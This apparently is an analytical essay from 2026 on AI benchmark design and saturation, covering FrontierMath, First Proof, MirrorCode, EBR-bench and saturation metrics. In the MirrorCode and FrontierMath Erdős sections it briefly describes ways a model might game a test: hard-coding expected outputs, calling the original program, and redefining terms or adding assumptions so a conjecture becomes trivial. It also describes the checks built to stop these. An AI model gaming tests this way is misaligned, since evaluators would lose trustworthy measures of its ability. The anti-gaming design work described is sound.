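EBR-bench, the benchmark whose runs Epoch AI cut back, is an example of early release. Models repeatedly play the first part of Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based board game, and can take notes between attempts. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark on 1 July 2026, its human baseline was one experienced player's recollection of achieving 20 of the 21 objectives. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models scored far lower and showed very little sign of learning.

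The builders kept working on the benchmark in public. From mid-July to mid-August, they paid 15 people $30 an hour to play for up to 60 hours each, which would have cost at most $27,000 before bonuses. They changed the scoring rule in July and ran more attempts per model. In August they found that results could depend heavily on how much text a model could accumulate before it had to summarise its progress. GPT-5.5's score differed by 13.3 percentage points between two settings.

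Then GPT-6 Astra found a way to use one card to bypass much of the strategy the builders wanted to measure. The best human player had used the same card. By 22 September, less than three months after the launch, Epoch AI had banned the card and issued a fourth version of the rules. Models were also starting to learn from repeated play. By October, in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives when it could play ten times instead of twice.

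If Epoch AI had waited for a proper human baseline and settled rules, it would have had much less time to record how models played before they showed this kind of learning. That is a strong argument for early release. But some early scores can't be compared directly with later ones, which makes it harder to follow progress over time. Epoch AI also warned at the launch that other tools or settings might bring out more of a model's ability, so early scores are weak evidence of the most a model can do.

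### After each jump

Burnham argues that whenever models have saturated a set of benchmarks in the past, people have come up with harder ones. Around the time of GPT-4, models mastered many simple tests of language and question answering. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then saturated some mathematics benchmarks, and coding agents have since saturated tests of practical software work. Some benchmarks also outlast a jump in capability. GPQA remained useful after reasoning models arrived and lasted about two years in all. Burnham credits the effort and expense that went into its questions, and Akhtar and colleagues also found a link between expert curation and resistance to saturation.

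Scores jumped again after the podcast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement in September 2026 listed scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. By early October, Epoch AI had released InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can automate AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reports that the early answer was no. So the pattern Burnham described held at least once more, and in an area where Anthropic had resorted to surveying its own staff earlier in the year.

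The pattern doesn't show that replacements will keep arriving in time. GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July 2026 that no later model had led for much more than three months. Builders who had to replace their tests after GPT-4 therefore had much longer to work before a better model appeared than builders have had since.

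### What a saturated test is good for

Burnham thinks a benchmark is still useful if models have saturated it by the day of release. People may have a vague feeling that models have improved, and they learn from the result what models can now do. Burnham's example is a benchmark that took four months to build and that models happened to master in that time. MirrorCode, the software benchmark that models partly saturated during development, was informative in this way.

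This is true for a customer who wants to know whether a model can handle a certain kind of work. But someone who needs an upper bound on the model's ability learns only that this test can't provide one. That can still be a useful warning, since a developer that had planned to cite a low score must find other evidence or add safeguards.

Burnham and Adamczewski don't answer this objection directly. Burnham comes closest by proposing to give models tasks they clearly can't do, perhaps every four months, and to use the failures as a baseline for spotting the next jump. These tests could show that a new ability had appeared, but they might do so only after the model had been in use for months, too late to help decide whether to release it.

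Burnham's list of open questions helps explain why upper bounds matter less to this side. In Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), Burnham begins with the economy, asking whether AI can do whole jobs, whether it is improving in areas where it could have a large economic effect, and how far other models trail the leaders. Burnham also asks why scores on different benchmarks rise together, how much models gain from thinking for longer, and how well training on some tasks carries over to others. The remaining questions are whether AI can do AI research, learn on the fly and come up with new ideas.

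Most of these questions involve comparing models or kinds of task, and a benchmark can help answer them without ruling anything out. Burnham is more guarded about the questions on AI research and learning on the fly, which come closest to the METR researcher's worry. Realistic AI research experiments use so much computing power that Burnham considers them expensive to reproduce in a benchmark at some scales and impractical at others. Burnham also accepts that if a model can pick up a dangerous skill after its release, no earlier test can establish an upper limit on what it will be able to do.

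## The case for replacing written questions with unsolved problems and tasks of adjustable size

Early trials and bigger budgets, the remedies that Burnham and Adamczewski favour, still require somebody to write each question and work out its answer. This limits the questions to ones that the author or a colleague can solve. But some answers are much easier to check than to find. A builder with a reliable check can set problems that nobody has solved, or tasks far too big for the builder to carry out. If that works, builders no longer need a rare expert to make every new item too hard for frontier models, and the pessimists' argument about cost is much weaker. Four benchmarks from 2026 apply this idea to different degrees, three in mathematics and one in software.

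### Checking a matrix in a second

A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. For example, the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) agree in the first position and differ in the second. Mathematicians had tried and failed to build one with 668 rows. A grid of that size has 446,224 cells, so there are 2^446,224 ways to fill it, far too many to search. But a program can check a proposed grid by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which takes an ordinary laptop about a second.

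Epoch AI made this one of its test problems in February 2026, which it could do without knowing the answer. In August, a researcher at Anthropic reported a solution and credited three people and the company's model Claude.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use the term "generator–verifier gap" for the difference between finding a solution and checking it. They point out that such a check can confirm a solution but can't show that none exists. If there were no Hadamard matrix with 668 rows, a program could reject wrong grids forever without proving that there isn't one. Most open problems in mathematics have no such gap, because they require a proof that something is true in every case, and somebody has to read the proof.

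### A checking program for each problem

The Hadamard problem belongs to FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI released as a pilot in January 2026 and expanded to 50 problems in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and a board of three mathematicians decides whether they matter enough to include. Even a problem in the lowest of the four importance tiers should be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams should have worked on it.

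According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, each problem has its own verifier. Some verifiers only check whether numbers satisfy an equation, while others run specialised mathematical software. Epoch AI tests the verifiers on related problems with known solutions. It also allows verifiers that provide strong evidence instead of proof. For example, an AI system that quickly factored certain very large integers would almost certainly have found a new method, but a few successes wouldn't prove that the method always works. A model can write code and search the web, and it gets four attempts at each problem.

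At the end of July, Stewart reported that AI had solved three of the problems. The Hadamard matrix problem followed in August, when mathematicians also solved a problem about a symmetry group called M23 with help from AI. That brought the total to at least five. Epoch AI at first credited the M23 result to people, because one of the mathematicians thought it practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI introduced the label "human + AI" for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

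Epoch AI also removed five problems between March and September: two because their verifiers might miss correct solutions, two because they were not interesting enough, and one because it might have no answer small enough to check. Years of failure by specialists can be weak evidence that a problem is important. One of the two problems dropped for lack of interest was the first that AI had solved, a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019. Brian had failed to prove it in several attempts since, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*.

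### Sixty-eight conjectures in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. With Lean, checking takes little effort for general statements as well as for objects like matrices. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, Adamczewski's co-author, runs a website that catalogues more than 1,200 problems posed or popularised by Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician. From the 652 that were still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the ones that seemed most difficult and interesting. A problem qualified only if a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The 68 conjectures he chose make up FrontierMath Erdős.

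Fifty of the conjectures already had Lean versions in a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to translate the other 18, and Bloom reviewed the translations. A model has to prove either the conjecture or its negation, so it can still solve the task if the conjecture is false. It gets one attempt, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no internet access. A separate program then rebuilds the proof in isolation and rejects any proof that relies on an extra assumption or redefines a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

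When Epoch AI launched the benchmark on 1 September, an early version of GPT-6 Astra had solved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models had solved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at roughly $10,000 per solution. They also reran GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
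| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems, although the successful attempts look cheap on their own. The table also shows that two out of three attempts failed on both Problem 548 and Problem 571, so a benchmark that allows one attempt could easily miss an ability that the model has.

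Eight weeks later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 as solved, a quarter of the total. That figure counts solutions by anyone, with any budget, and isn't any model's score. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release in early October. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results in that release, from about 4,000 open problems that OpenAI had given its model. OpenAI classed 63% of the results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases, and 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof.

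*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported in May that an AI agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the set depended on what volunteers had chosen to translate into Lean, and that some of its statements were only parts or variants of problems. Bloom's 68 problems were meant to be harder, but a larger share of them were solved in two months.

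### Thirty referees and a 24-hour limit

Much research mathematics is still difficult to write in Lean. First Proof, a nonprofit run by mathematicians, has people read the proofs instead. Its contributors have already solved each problem in their own research but have not published the solution. The problems are therefore still limited to what people can solve, but contributors don't have to turn a theorem into a question with a short answer, as contributors to the original FrontierMath had to.

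For the third batch, mathematicians submitted problems in August and September 2026, each with a proof of at most 12 pages. The organisers chose ten after a round of refereeing (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). In early October they ran five AI systems on the problems, giving each system 24 hours and no human help. About thirty experts then met at Carnegie Mellon University for two days to grade the anonymous solutions.

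Two or three referees scored each solution for correctness on a scale from −1 to 1, and a mean of at least 0.5 counted as a pass. A system that gave no answer scored zero, while a wrong proof could score lower. Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined half of the problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

The best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten. An academic team built it to call several models many times and check their work. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. MerLean, from another academic team, solved four, and Siege solved three. Humanize, which uses a model that anyone can download, solved none. First Proof (2026) gives the running costs as $1,888 for ProofCouncil, $36 for GPT-6 Astra and about $2,000 for Humanize. GPT-6 Astra cost about $5 per correct solution, while ProofCouncil's two extra solutions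 cost more than $900 each.

Running costs are also falling. *ProofCouncil* (2026) put its cost at about $350 per problem in the previous batch, compared with about $190 in October. ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than before, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against combining the batches because the problems and the scoring had changed.

Every problem in First Proof's third batch was solved by at least one system, so a fourth batch of similar difficulty would leave the best systems little room to improve. Adamczewski and Bloom had already suggested that First Proof's problems might be too easy for current AI. First Proof's great advantage is speed. The organisers went from choosing problems to publishing results in less than three months and plan the next batch for January 2027, so they don't need to guess how good models will be a year and a half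 ahead.

### Rebuilding a program without its source code

Adamczewski wanted a kind of task that a builder could make harder indefinitely without changing the rules. In MirrorCode, a model gets a program's documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not read. It has to write a new program that behaves exactly the same way. The original serves as the answer key, because running it on any input gives the right output. A builder therefore doesn't have to solve a task before setting it, even if the task would take an engineer months.

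The 25 target programs range from small utilities to programs of roughly 100,000 lines. Adamczewski told Epoch AI's podcast that the same method could in principle extend to some of the largest software projects ever written, which have tens of millions of lines. Each target has hundreds or thousands of tests, and about a third of them stay hidden from the model so that it can't pass by storing the expected outputs in a table. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test. The original program is absent during scoring, so the model's program can't call it to get the answers.

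*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results in April, and the full release followed in June. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Claude Opus 4.7 then led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes one case in which Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI guesses that an engineer without AI would have needed between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions of the toolkit failed one of 2,001 tests, so they don't count as solved under the strict rule.

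Models mastered many of the early tasks before the release, but the builders could keep the rules and add larger programs. With a conventional benchmark, they might have had to start again. This is good evidence that adjustable size helps. When the podcast was recorded, Adamczewski guessed that models with a larger budget could probably complete all tasks up to about 100,000 lines.

Larger tasks also take longer to run. One attempt at one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's public ranking uses 30 tasks with three attempts each, so if every attempt cost that much, testing one model would cost $234,000. Recent models have rarely led for much more than three months, and a 19-day test would take about a fifth of that time. The ranking limits each attempt to seven days, which shortens the wait but rules out runs as long as 19 days.

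The meaning of a high score is also uncertain. The target programs are open source, so models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they had apparently memorised, which suggests that memory doesn't explain most of the results. The tasks are also unusually precise. Models can compare their work with a finished program, which an engineer with a vague request from a customer can't do. Adamczewski thinks models can persist for so long because they can always measure their progress.

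### What a solved problem is still good for

A published proof may enter the training data of later models, so Epoch AI retires an Open Problem once anyone solves it and gives no percentage scores for the benchmark. Epoch AI can report that AI has solved a particular problem, but not that one model scores 30% and another 40%.

For FrontierMath Erdős, Epoch AI proposes to drop problems solved before a new model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. This deals with contamination but distorts the comparison. All five problems that GPT-6 Astra solved are among the 17 that had been solved by late October. If testers drop those 17, GPT-6 Astra's recorded score on the remaining 51 is zero, the same as for models that never solved anything. A successor that solved three of the 51 would appear to be the first to make any progress, even if it was only slightly better. The remaining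 problems are also likely to be harder than those solved first, so scores from different years won't form a reliable trend.

A solved problem still allows one comparison between models. Epoch AI points out that if a later model fails on a problem that an earlier one solved, this is evidence that the later model is weaker, since contamination could only have helped it. First Proof avoids reuse by finding ten new problems for each batch, but the difficulty then changes between batches. MirrorCode is easier to reuse, and its builders have held back three of the 25 programs.

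### How hard is a problem that nobody has solved?

An unsolved problem may be close to being solved, or it may be impossible. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that between 10% and 40% of its Open Problems have no solution that a verifier could confirm. In a set of 50, the highest possible score would then be somewhere between 30 and 45, so a model that had solved 30 might have anywhere from 0 to 15 solvable problems left. The Erdős benchmark largely avoids this because a disproof also counts, although a few conjectures might be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's basic assumptions.

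This makes failures hard to interpret, which is a serious weakness for anyone who wants an upper bound. By the September launch, GPT-6 Astra had completed 172 attempts on 56 of the conjectures without solving any. By 29 October, 12 more of the 68 had been resolved, and at least five of those must have been among the 56. The earlier failures were a poor guide to how long the problems would remain unsolved. Bloom had warned that some might have surprisingly simple solutions.

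Lean adds another difficulty because a model can find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane. The proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result the proof relied on. A model with a $300 budget could run out of money during a translation like that and be scored as failing even though it had found a proof.

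The benchmark also could not rank most models at first, because four of the five tied at zero in September, like the stagnant test D among the invented benchmarks. Successes are much easier to interpret. Burnham argues that the solution to an open problem is itself something people care about, because a mathematician already wanted the answer. Epoch AI's results showed that AI could solve important open problems without human guidance, at a known price, but they gave much less information about what AI could not do.

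### Where the next problems come from

In a discussion with Adamczewski, Burnham said that a shortage of ideas limits the growth of Open Problems. A problem has to be unsolved, interesting to mathematicians and checkable by a program, and Burnham doesn't think AI is good at finding such problems. Many mathematicians can contribute at once, but Burnham reviewed every submission. Epoch AI's main cost for the benchmark is paying mathematicians, because the problems and their verifiers take a lot of work. Experts are therefore still needed, although unsolved problems were supposed to make them unnecessary. They choose the problems and write the verifiers instead of finding the answers.

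The need for checkable solutions also narrows the subject matter. Open Problems favours combinatorics and number theory, and problems whose solution is a specific object or algorithm. Epoch AI concedes that AI may be especially good at this kind of mathematics. Lean covers much more, but the problem must still be one that can be stated with the definitions in its library.

Choosing existing problems is cheaper than inventing them, but the supply of famous ones is limited. Bloom's 68 conjectures were about a tenth of the open problems on the website, and a second selection would have to use ones Bloom thought less difficult or interesting. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release included apparent proofs of 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) wrote in December that dozens of open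 problems had been solved in a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of all.

Mathematicians will keep posing new problems, and some solutions will raise further questions. But new problems lack the record of failed attempts that made the old ones useful as tests, so someone has to judge their difficulty from scratch. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it harder to discover the right statements than to prove them. If that is generally true, a good supply of new problems will depend on relatively few mathematicians.

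### Paying people to read proofs

First Proof began without funding or formal grading. Together, AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems in its first batch, but Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that AI systems make mistakes no human who understood the terms would make. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Litt says they may also overstate a published result or bury an error in a tedious calculation. A referee therefore can't skim the routine parts, as one might with a trusted colleague's proof.

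The organisers therefore hired referees for the second batch. The third involved thirty experts over two days, or up to 60 person-days of work. At a hypothetical fee of $800 a day, that would cost $48,000, more than a thousand times the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on the problems. This expense recurs whenever a new system needs testing, while checking a Lean proof costs almost nothing.

Referees do catch problems that Lean doesn't check for. They judged that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, and gave a third of ProofCouncil's solutions negative marks for exposition. A mathematician who wants to use a proof has to understand it and know which parts are new. Human grading may be worth the cost for that purpose, but it gives up the savings that made it attractive to use problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find.

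### Evidence from people at work

No program can safely check whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. For these dangers, the METR researcher and others look to evidence other than benchmarks. Uplift studies, which compare a group using AI with a group working without it, need many participants because people vary so much.

Uplift studies, like benchmarks, get more expensive as tasks get longer. A common rule for planning them is n = 16σ²/d², where n is the number of tasks each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference, σ is the spread of working times on a logarithmic scale, and d is the difference to detect on the same scale. Suppose AI cuts working time by 25%, so d is about 0.29, and σ is 1. Each group then needs about 190 tasks. If a task takes two hours without AI and specialists earn $100 an hour, the study costs about $67,000 in wages. If a task takes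 40 hours, wages come to about $1.3 million, and 38 people sharing the work equally would each need almost nine full-time weeks.

Records of ordinary work are quicker to use. Stewart describes an analysis of 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Epoch AI had AI models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days produced work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. No engineer could do that much in a day alone, so AI had probably helped. The study required no volunteers or control group, but its result depends on the AI models' estimates, and it doesn't cover fields whose work leaves no public record.

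A survey of experts, like Anthropic's survey of 16 of its researchers about Claude Opus 4.6, is faster still. It takes a few hours of staff time, but the answers may be poor. When asked how much AI speeds up benchmark building, Adamczewski noted that METR had found people bad at estimating this, then guessed a factor of two. A larger survey would average out individual errors but not a misjudgement that most respondents share.

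Assessors inside a company could see evidence that neither surveys nor outside tests reveal. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs in its October release, and summaries of the model's attempts at those ten problems. Assessors with access to the company's records could find out how much it had spent on the failures and how much its staff had helped, and they could examine a model before its release. The work requires specialists whom both the company and the public trust, and an agreement on what they may see and publish. Negotiating that agreement may take months, but the assessors could then study one model after another without starting again.

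## How long benchmarks last, and whether their lives are getting shorter

Builders turned to unsolved problems and adjustable tasks partly because they believed ordinary benchmarks were saturating too fast. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. A team can plan its replacements if benchmarks keep lasting about two years, but even a fast team will soon be too slow if each generation lasts half as long as the one before.

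### Score histories of the five benchmarks

The table below has separate rows for SWE-bench and its cleaned-up version, and for the two parts of FrontierMath. Tiers 1–3 are the base set, and Tier 4 is 50 exceptionally hard problems that Epoch AI added in July 2025. The last column refers to the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models by a weighted average of several benchmarks.

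| Benchmark | Release | Early score | First score above 80% | Later score | Dropped from the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 44% (GPT-3) | March 2023 (GPT-4, 86%) | Not in OpenAI's September 2026 tables | Original not listed; harder version MMLU-Pro dropped January 2026 |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 2% (Claude 2) | None; developers moved to Verified | Not in OpenAI's September 2026 tables | Not listed |
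| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | 39% (GPT-4) | December 2024 (o3, 88%) | 96% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | September 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% (GPT-4o) | November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, 81%) | Not in OpenAI's September 2026 tables | Not listed; OpenAI itself gave it up by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | November 2024 | Under 2% | Date unclear | 38% (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) | Not listed |
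| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 9% (o1) | Not by September 2026 | 65% with tools (Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026) | October 2026 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 2% (Grok 4) | By September 2026 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Not listed |

The scores from September 2026 come from OpenAI's tables comparing GPT-6 Astra with other companies' models. Gemini 3 Pro's 38% on Tiers 1–3 is old. The best models must now score much higher, because GPT-6 Astra has nearly finished Tier 4, which Epoch AI built to be harder.

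Models took 30 months to reach 80% on MMLU, 13 on GPQA Diamond, 15 on SWE-bench Verified and at most 14 on Tier 4. After 20 months, they had not reached 80% on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools. These histories support the claim that benchmarks from 2023 onwards have saturated faster than MMLU did. They don't show benchmark lives getting steadily shorter since 2023, and Humanity's Last Exam has already lasted longer than the other three newer benchmarks.

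A benchmark can be retired at a very different time from when a model first passes 80% on it. Artificial Analysis (2026) kept GPQA Diamond in its index for 21 months after a model had passed 80%, then removed it as saturated. It dropped Humanity's Last Exam while the test still had plenty of headroom. The replacement, HLE-Diamond, is a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on the reasoning half, but on the knowledge half Opus 5.5 scored 58% and GPT-6 Astra scored 50%. Only the knowledge questions still separate these two models, so a builder who wants a longer-lasting test might start with those.

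A benchmark can also stop being useful because people no longer trust it, even if models have not reached its ceiling. This happened with SWE-bench Verified. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI found that its tests rejected some working solutions and that scores increasingly reflected what models had seen in training.

### From 2% to 98% on Tier 4

In July 2025 Grok 4 solved 2% of Tier 4's 48 secret problems, although Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes technical errors on eight of them. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems that autumn and six in a separate run. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight different problems across the two runs. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19% in November.

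Around the same time, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how much of the benchmark existing models could solve. By October 2025, models had between them solved 57% of the problems at least once. Burnham gave GPT-5 a hundred more attempts at each of ten problems that it had failed 32 times, and it solved none. The article concluded that all existing models together would probably solve less than 70%, even with many attempts. That estimate was reasonable for the models of the day, but it did not cover how soon better ones would arrive.

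In early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the 48 FrontierMath Tier 4 problems. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the problems and removed seven, leaving 41 secret ones (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). By early September, GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41. It solved the last one later that month, according to a Chinese news article (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

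Better models account for only part of this rise. Corrected answers raise scores, and in November 2025 Epoch AI also let models use ten times as much text per problem. The evidence suggests that OpenAI's access to 28 of the original 48 problems did not contribute. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, though with so few problems the difference could be due to chance. Anthropic had no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88% on the corrected set.

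### An index of saturation

Five benchmarks are too few to support a general claim about useful lives. Akhtar and colleagues examined 60, with the saturation index that they built from their definition. It compares the best model's score, s₁, with that of the fifth-best, s₅. The gap matters only if it is large compared with the error expected from a test of limited size, so they divide one by the other:

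R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m]

Here m is the effective number of items. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark highly saturated at 0.7 or above, and very highly saturated at 0.9 or above.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86% on a test with 400 items. The study's default sets m to the square root of the number of items, which is 20. The error is then 10.3 percentage points, R is 0.39 and the index is 0.86, which counts as highly saturated. If m were instead 400, the obvious choice, the error would be about 2.3 points, R would be 1.74 and the index would be 0.05, which is low.

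| Benchmark | Best score | Fifth-best score | Items | Index with default m | Index with full m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 86% | 400 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | 93.7% | 198 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 73.2% | 41 | 0.18 | Below 0.001 |

The last two rows apply the formula to the models in OpenAI's September tables. On the default setting, the formula classifies GPQA Diamond as very highly saturated, in agreement with Artificial Analysis. It does not classify Tier 4 that way, although OpenAI calls Tier 4 saturated. GPT-6 Astra had almost no room left to improve on Tier 4, but the test still separated the models behind it. OpenAI therefore needed a harder test immediately, but someone choosing between the other models could have kept using Tier 4 for a while.

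Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Using the full number would make the errors on the largest tests so small that those tests would almost never look saturated. That concern is sensible, but the square root is a drastic fix. On a 400-item test with a top score of 90%, the fifth-best model can trail by six points and the benchmark will still count as highly saturated, although a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance. When they repeated the analysis with the full number of items, benchmarks kept roughly the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of the five categories. Their ranking of benchmarks is therefore much more trustworthy than any count of how many are saturated.

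The formula also doesn't account for how close the scores are to the ceiling. If the third-best model is used in place of the fifth, the invented benchmarks C and D from the first section both get an index of 0.99, although only C's best models are near the ceiling.

### Old and new benchmarks in one snapshot

Akhtar and colleagues started with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports by major AI developers between 2022 and late 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had current results for several models, then added others to fill gaps, for a final sample of 60. These benchmarks are all text-only and range in age from one month to nine and a half years. By the default index, 29 were highly saturated, including 14 that were very highly saturated.

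Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those released in the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. The trend was too weak to rule out chance, but Akhtar and colleagues still call age one of the two best predictors of saturation, because it had one of the most consistent effects in a statistical model that included all the properties.

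The trend is weaker than it would be if every benchmark had the same chance of becoming saturated in each year of its life. At that constant rate, if the newest group is a year old on average and 43% of it is already saturated, about 94% of benchmarks should be saturated after five years. The real figure for the oldest group is far lower. Newer benchmarks may be saturating faster than older ones did at the same age. It is also possible that developers had already abandoned the old tests that saturated quickly, so mostly durable ones were left to enter the sample. Data from a single date can't separate these explanations, but a record of the month in which each benchmark became saturated could.

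The other good predictor was size, as benchmarks with more items were less saturated. This is partly arithmetic, because the formula gives a larger test a smaller error, and therefore a lower index for the same gap between models. But more items are still useful because they can distinguish between models that are closer together, which matters most near the ceiling, where all the gaps are small.

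### Do secrecy and expert authors help?

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping a test secret delays saturation, and their conference slides list private test sets among the things that do not prevent it. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study provides very little evidence about whether secrecy helps. Even if secrecy halved a benchmark's risk of being saturated, from 48% to 24%, there would be about a one in four chance of finding two or more of the four saturated, which would look like no benefit.

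Secrecy can also be worthwhile without making a test last longer. Tier 4 lasted little more than a year although nearly all its problems were secret, but the held-out problems made it possible to check that the scores were honest. Artificial Analysis raised the share of tests with secret questions or answers in its index from 20% in June 2026 to 40% in September and 60% in October, with the stated purpose of preventing gaming.

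The study found that benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. However, the crowdsourced ones were generally older, so the comparison rests on the few cases where the ages overlap. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles from 2019, as an example of an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years. It has since saturated, with five models scoring either 97.5% or 98.5% on its first version in OpenAI's September tables.

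Several other properties made no clear difference. Open-ended questions lasted no longer than multiple-choice ones. Tests in several languages looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Frequently cited benchmarks were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant after Akhtar and colleagues adjusted for age. Benchmarks with known faults were also more saturated, but they were older, and people had had longer to find their faults, so the faults may have little to do with the saturation.

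### One scale for successive tests

When a new benchmark replaces a saturated one, scores start again from a different level. When Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its Intelligence Index in January 2026, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder, although no model had become worse.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is meant to solve this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale. Epoch AI borrowed the approach from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

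1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty is expected to score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models become more capable.

In an invented example, an old test has a difficulty of 120, a new one has a difficulty of 140, and both have a slope of 0.1.

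| Model | Capability | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 50% | 12% |
| Second | 140 | 88% | 50% |
| Third | 160 | 98% | 88% |

Each model is 20 points more capable than the one before. Going from the second model to the third adds only ten percentage points on the old test, which looks like a slowdown, but it adds 38 on the new test. Suppose the first model took only the old test and the third took only the new one. They can still be compared because the second model took both, and its much lower score on the new test shows how much harder that test is. In practice, Epoch AI knows only the scores, so it estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from many models' results on 41 benchmarks.

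Epoch AI sets the scale's arbitrary units by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and there is no maximum score. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). In November, Stewart reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

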